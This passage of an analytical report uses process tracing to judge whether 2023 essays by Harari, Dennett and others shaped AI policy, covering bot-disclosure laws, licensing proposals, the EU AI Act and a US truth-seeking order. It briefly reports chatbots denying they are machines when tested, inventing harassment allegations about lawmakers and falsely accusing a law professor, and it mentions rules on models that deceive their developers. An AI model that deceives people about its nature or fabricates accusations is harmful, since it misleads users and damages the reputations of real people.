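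Quotation in a policy document is the easiest link to show, but it is the weakest evidence that a framing caused a policy. *An Ethical AI Future* (Muirhead, 2023), a British policy report, quotes Harari's line "We should regulate AI before it regulates us" at the front, next to one from Stuart Russell. Writers often pick such quotations after deciding what to recommend.

California's 2018 bot law is an example of good evidence that an outside group changed a bill's text. An early version covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot to mislead people, and it required large platforms to investigate users' reports, normally within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worried that the bill would harm parodies and art projects. EFF reports that it worked with the office of Senator Robert Hertzberg, who wrote the bill, to remove the parts it considered dangerous.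 The final law covers only bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote, and it puts no duty on platforms.

EFF exaggerates a little when it describes the original bill as aimed at all bots, and other critics also had free-speech concerns. But the bill changed between drafts, a named group had asked for the change, and the bill's author confirmed in Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature, But Not Without Opposition* (2018) that he had narrowed it to address concerns. There is no known comparable record for any of the 2023 essays.

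### Process tracing and its two tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each step from cause to effect should have left. Political scientists who use it distinguish several tests, and two matter most here.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to survive. A suspect who was abroad on the night of a murder didn't commit it in person, but being in town proves little, because thousands of others were there too. For policy, the usual hoop test is the order of events, since an essay cannot have inspired a bill written before it.

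A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly prove a claim. Failing to find it means little, because such evidence is usually missing even when the claim is true. In policy, the evidence would be a drafter naming an essay as the reason for a clause.

Some invented numbers show why the two tests work so differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an essay shaped a bill. If it did, the drafters would credit it in an official document 20% of the time, and if it didn't, 1% of the time. After finding such a credit, the probability that the essay shaped the bill is

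(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

Legislative staff rarely cite the magazine articles they read, so a missing citation is weak evidence that an essay had no effect. It lowers the probability of an effect only from 10% to about 8%. A decorative quotation is also weak evidence that the essay had an effect. If drafters the essay hadn't influenced would still quote it 15% of the time, finding the quotation raises the probability only from 10% to 13%.

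### Why remedies are often older than the problem

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why the order of events often doesn't fit a simple causal story. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the American government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that problems, remedies and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a remedy for years while few people listen. When a problem becomes pressing and the political mood is right, a "policy window" opens briefly, and whoever has a remedy ready attaches it to the problem.

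In 2023 ChatGPT made AI a pressing problem for policymakers, while politicians' regret over social media and the approaching American election helped create the political mood for action. The policy window was clearly open by 13 June, when Schumer (2023) announced in *Artificial Intelligence* the first all-senators briefing devoted solely to AI. But ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the essays had all appeared by then, so the date does not show how much each contributed.

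Kingdon found that academics influenced the choice of remedies more than the agenda. The commentators of 2023 wrote mostly for newspapers and magazines, which are better suited to making a problem feel urgent than to drafting legislation. If Kingdon's account holds for AI, the commentators' influence should be easier to find in what officials paid attention to than in what officials enacted.

### Disclosure

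The main proposals for making machines identify themselves appeared in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Toby Walsh proposes a "Turing Red Flag law" |
| September 2018 | California's governor signs the bot law |
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes its draft AI Act, with disclosure in Article 52 |
| 28 April 2023 | The Economist publishes Harari's essay |
| 16 May 2023 | The Atlantic publishes Dennett's essay, and witnesses from IBM and OpenAI call for disclosure in the Senate |

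*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) takes its name from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh, a computer scientist, wanted autonomous systems to be designed so that people were unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and to identify themselves at the start of every interaction. The rule would have covered driverless cars and online poker as well as conversation. When Walsh asked Siri, Apple's assistant, whether it was a computer, it would "neither confirm nor deny" this. Walsh also worried about children, patients with dementia and people who might fall in love with a machine, and all three concerns became familiar in 2023.

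California's law had a different origin. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis of the bill, relied heavily on a New York Times investigation of a company that sold Twitter followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, at least 55,000 of which used real people's personal details. The analysis quoted the newspaper's description of such accounts as "counterfeit coins", so even the comparison with fake money appeared in a legislative document five years before Dennett's essay.

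The other grounds were political. According to ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' association, a later Senate analysis cited the messages that Russian agents had spread on social media around the 2016 election. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018) also linked the bill to those messages and added the risk to children. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) called the resulting law the first of its kind in the United States.

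The European Commission's 2021 draft already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes. An expert group advising the Commission had made a similar recommendation in 2019. Its members included philosophers such as Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger, so scholars from outside computer science may well have influenced the European rule. If so, they did it as committee members, four years before the famous essays appeared.

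The claim that Harari or Dennett supplied the remedy therefore fails the hoop test, though they could still have helped to widen it. The duty to mark synthetic material in a form that software can detect resembles Dennett's watermark and was not in the 2021 draft. However, the pause letter and Emily Bender's group had also called for watermarks, and several AI companies promised them in July 2023, so the timing cannot show that the duty came from Dennett. His most distinctive ideas, life sentences and warning software in every phone, did not appear in the main laws that followed.

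The Senate hearing on the morning of Dennett's publication complicates the same claim, because two companies called for disclosure there. Hendrix records that IBM's Christina Montgomery told senators that nobody "should be tricked into interacting with an AI system". She was describing precision regulation, an approach IBM had promoted since January 2020. Altman agreed that people need to know when they are talking to an AI.

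Dennett's idea reached the hearing through Gary Marcus, but its influence can't be traced beyond that. The computer scientist Philip Wadler posted part of Dennett's essay in August 2023 and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law. Marcus was still campaigning for one almost three years later in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), where he also wanted to stop chatbots from using the first person.

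There is better evidence that Harari's framing influenced policy. In 2025, California Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have extended the 2018 law to bots used for any purpose. EFF objected that a disclosure rule for all bots would violate the constitutional right to free speech. In reply, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) argued that the state has an important interest in letting people know whether they are talking to a machine, and quoted a passage from Harari's 2024 book *Nexus* in support. The passage reworks a line from a New York Times article that Harari co-wrote in March 2023.

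That quotation supported a legal argument, but the rule was already in the bill and derived from the 2018 law. The committee amended the bill in response to other people's concerns, including a privacy group's complaint that the definition of a bot seemed to treat some bots as persons.

The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) made the case for it using tests in which WIRED journalists had got chatbots to deny being machines, and did not draw on Harari or Dennett. A Senate committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The clearest citation of Harari by a legislature is therefore in the file of a bill that did not pass.

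Supporters of newer disclosure bills mostly give other reasons. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Senator Curtis's office, quotes Senator Brian Schatz as wanting labels so that people "aren't fooled or scammed". IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human* reports that supporters of another bill emphasised young people's confusion. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a privacy organisation, would require companies to regularly make clear that their chatbots are not people. Dennett would have welcomed that requirement, but privacy groups had their own reasons to want it.

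Harari and Dennett probably made disclosure easier to explain and defend, but no known committee report, floor speech or staff account credits either of them with a clause in an enacted law.

### A licensing agency and review before release

The proposal for a licensing agency passes the hoop test because the calls for an agency came before the Senate framework. Marcus and Altman both called for a federal agency as witnesses in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with licensing and testing in September. But the two witnesses asked for much the same thing with different motives, so which of them influenced the framework cannot be inferred from the order of events.

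The details of the framework give a little evidence about what influenced it. The senators made a model's ability one of their criteria for a licence, which is closer to Altman's plan than to Marcus's threshold of 100 million users. They also named GPT-4 as a model that should need a licence, although Altman had told them that licensing was not meant for the models of 2023. They seem to have taken licensing further than the industry wanted.

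Parts of the framework predated the testimony. In his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He did not mention a licence. Senator Michael Bennet had proposed a new federal agency for digital platforms in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. So Marcus was probably not the source of either the testing requirement or the agency proposal, though he supported both as a scientist who was not speaking for a company.

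Blumenthal's remarks may reflect earlier conversations. He thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators "privately in helping to guide what we're going to do". *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers on the eve of the hearing. Sarah West helps to run the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies. In comments quoted by the institute, she said the friendly hearing showed how effective such private events were. She also objected to executives who encouraged the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand.

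These meetings gave Altman a chance few professors had to influence the senators, but they don't show what he changed. His access also doesn't explain the outcome, because Congress never created the agency. By May 2025 he was telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Most likely, Marcus and Altman together made licensing respectable enough for two senators to propose it. The senators already favoured testing, and nothing either witness asked for on licensing became federal law.

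### Control

Clauses on control are better documented, but the records point mainly to computer scientists and to organisations that had worked on the subject for years.

In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, members of the European Parliament drafting the AI Act replied with their own letter. They promised rules in the Act "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models that companies adapt for many uses, and called for a global summit (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with what they called its core message, that AI needed significant political attention, according to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI systems*. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the demand for a pause unnecessarily alarmist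 but described it as "another signal" in DP Tribune's *EU seeks AI regulation*.

This is close to conclusive evidence that the letter influenced the agenda, since people drafting a law named it and explained what they took from it. Max Tegmark, a physicist, had initiated the letter, so it is also the best evidence that someone from outside computer science affected legislators' attention in 2023. But Tudorache's word "another" implies that the drafters had already received other signals. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* noted that the Act had been in draft for nearly two years. The drafters also did not adopt the pause that the letter proposed. Since the letter warned about propaganda and untruth as well as loss of control, its effect cannot be credited to one framing.

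Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the European Commission, gave TVBS News a different explanation: "Without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed." A drafter's account is the evidence sought in the smoking-gun test, and Mazzini credits a product rather than an argument. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) similarly observes that ChatGPT's popularity took European legislators by surprise.

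Mazzini was probably right about the final chapter but not about the subject as a whole. The EU's member governments agreed on some rules for general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, and had been drafting them for months. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied for such rules before ChatGPT's release. TVBS News links the Act's concept of "systemic risk" to the letter and to President Biden's executive order. Both may have contributed, but the EU had already used the concept in its 2022 law on online platforms.

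On 13 September 2023 a still more prominent speaker, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023), read the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address*. She attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts", a description that covers Dennett, who had signed it. She then pointed to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement, and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

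She quoted the statement, and it may have made her plea to adopt the Act quickly more persuasive. The idea for the panel could not have come from it, because its 22 words contain no proposal for an institution. France and Canada had suggested an international panel on AI in 2018.

In the United States, people who feared loss of control also had money and staff. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the biggest funders of their movement, and reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, was paying for fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were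 helping fund a separate group of fellows in Senate offices.

Unlike an essayist, a fellow can sit in the room while colleagues write a bill. But both groups had that opportunity, and no published draft shows which sentences a fellow wrote.

Some claims about this network's influence come from people with reasons to exaggerate. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as writing that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had reason to be proud of that influence, while the article was meant to alarm readers about it. Even if the claim is true, it is about executives, whose views become law only if legislators adopt them.

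Habryka also traced Elon Musk's views to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The pause letter cited the same book, and European legislators answered the letter, so there is a short documented link between Bostrom and the people drafting a law. His ideas had also had nine years to spread among computer scientists. Bostrom may therefore have had more influence on this subject than any of the scholars who began warning about chatbots in 2023.

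The best evidence of influence on a bill's text comes from California. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its lobbying arm was an official sponsor of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise on a replacement. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, credited the group's report when he expanded another of his bills, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

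This passes the smoking-gun test for supplying parts of a remedy that became law. Cuéllar counts as a non-specialist expert, though he contributed through an official working group, much as the philosophers who advised the European Commission had.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as its villain before signing the 2023 order, and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed also described Biden as alarmed by voice cloning and by fake images of himself. The anecdote is a reminder that officials pick up both fears from many places, though the film should not be credited with the order.

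### The "truth-seeking" order

Of the four cases, only President Trump's July 2025 order on the AI models that federal agencies buy made truthfulness itself a requirement. It came two years after the complaints about chatbots' falsehoods, so the case passes the simplest hoop test, which is that a cause must come before its effect.

The order's stated grounds suggest a different cause, disputes about political bias. Besides the altered images of popes and American founders, the order cites a model that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who campaigns against diversity programmes, with helping to define "woke" for the order. This is direct evidence that Rufo was a source of one of the order's central ideas.

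Even the concern with accuracy had an earlier official source. The order builds on one that Trump signed in December 2020, which required federal agencies to make sure their uses of AI were accurate and reliable.

The phrase "truth-seeking" may come partly from Musk, who announced plans in April 2023 for "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He accused OpenAI of training its chatbot to be politically correct, but he also presented truth-seeking as a safeguard against loss of control, arguing that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans. The shared phrase suggests his influence but doesn't prove it, and the order does not mention loss of control.

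The scholars who complained about false output may have helped make truthfulness a familiar standard for judging chatbots. But there is no sign that their arguments led to this order, and there is good evidence that a dispute over political bias did.

### Regret, access and the incidents themselves

At the May 2023 hearing, the senators gave their own reason for acting. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that it had voted unanimously the week before to approve four bills on online child abuse. Marcus also said that the country had acted too slowly on social media.

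If regret was the main cause, AI bills would likely resemble bills about social media, with protection for children and the right to sue companies. The 2025 GUARD Act on companion chatbots for minors fits well, and so does the 2023 framework, which denies AI companies the legal immunity that websites have. Regret explains much less about the rules on models that deceive their developers, since social media had no real equivalent.

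If industry access shaped policy, rules that cost companies little should have done best. Disclosure costs little, and Microsoft supported AB 410 in the California Senate, where the Judiciary Committee recorded no opposition, but the bill still stalled. Access may help explain why legislators preferred labels to the prison sentences Dennett proposed, but it did not guarantee that even a labeling bill would become law.

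The chatbots' failures could also have influenced legislators directly. In 2024 Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored a bill to make companies warn users that a chatbot's answers might be wrong. Vanel told City & State (2024) that the proposal had quickly won support, and pointed out that Meta's chatbot had been inventing harassment allegations about lawmakers. His office tested eight popular chatbots and found that only half gave consistent warnings.

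Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law on companion chatbots, campaigned for it with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot.

Experts sometimes brought such incidents to officials' attention. Marcus and Russell, for example, told senators about the law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. But when a chatbot made up accusations against Vanel's colleagues, they could see the problem without a psychologist's explanation.
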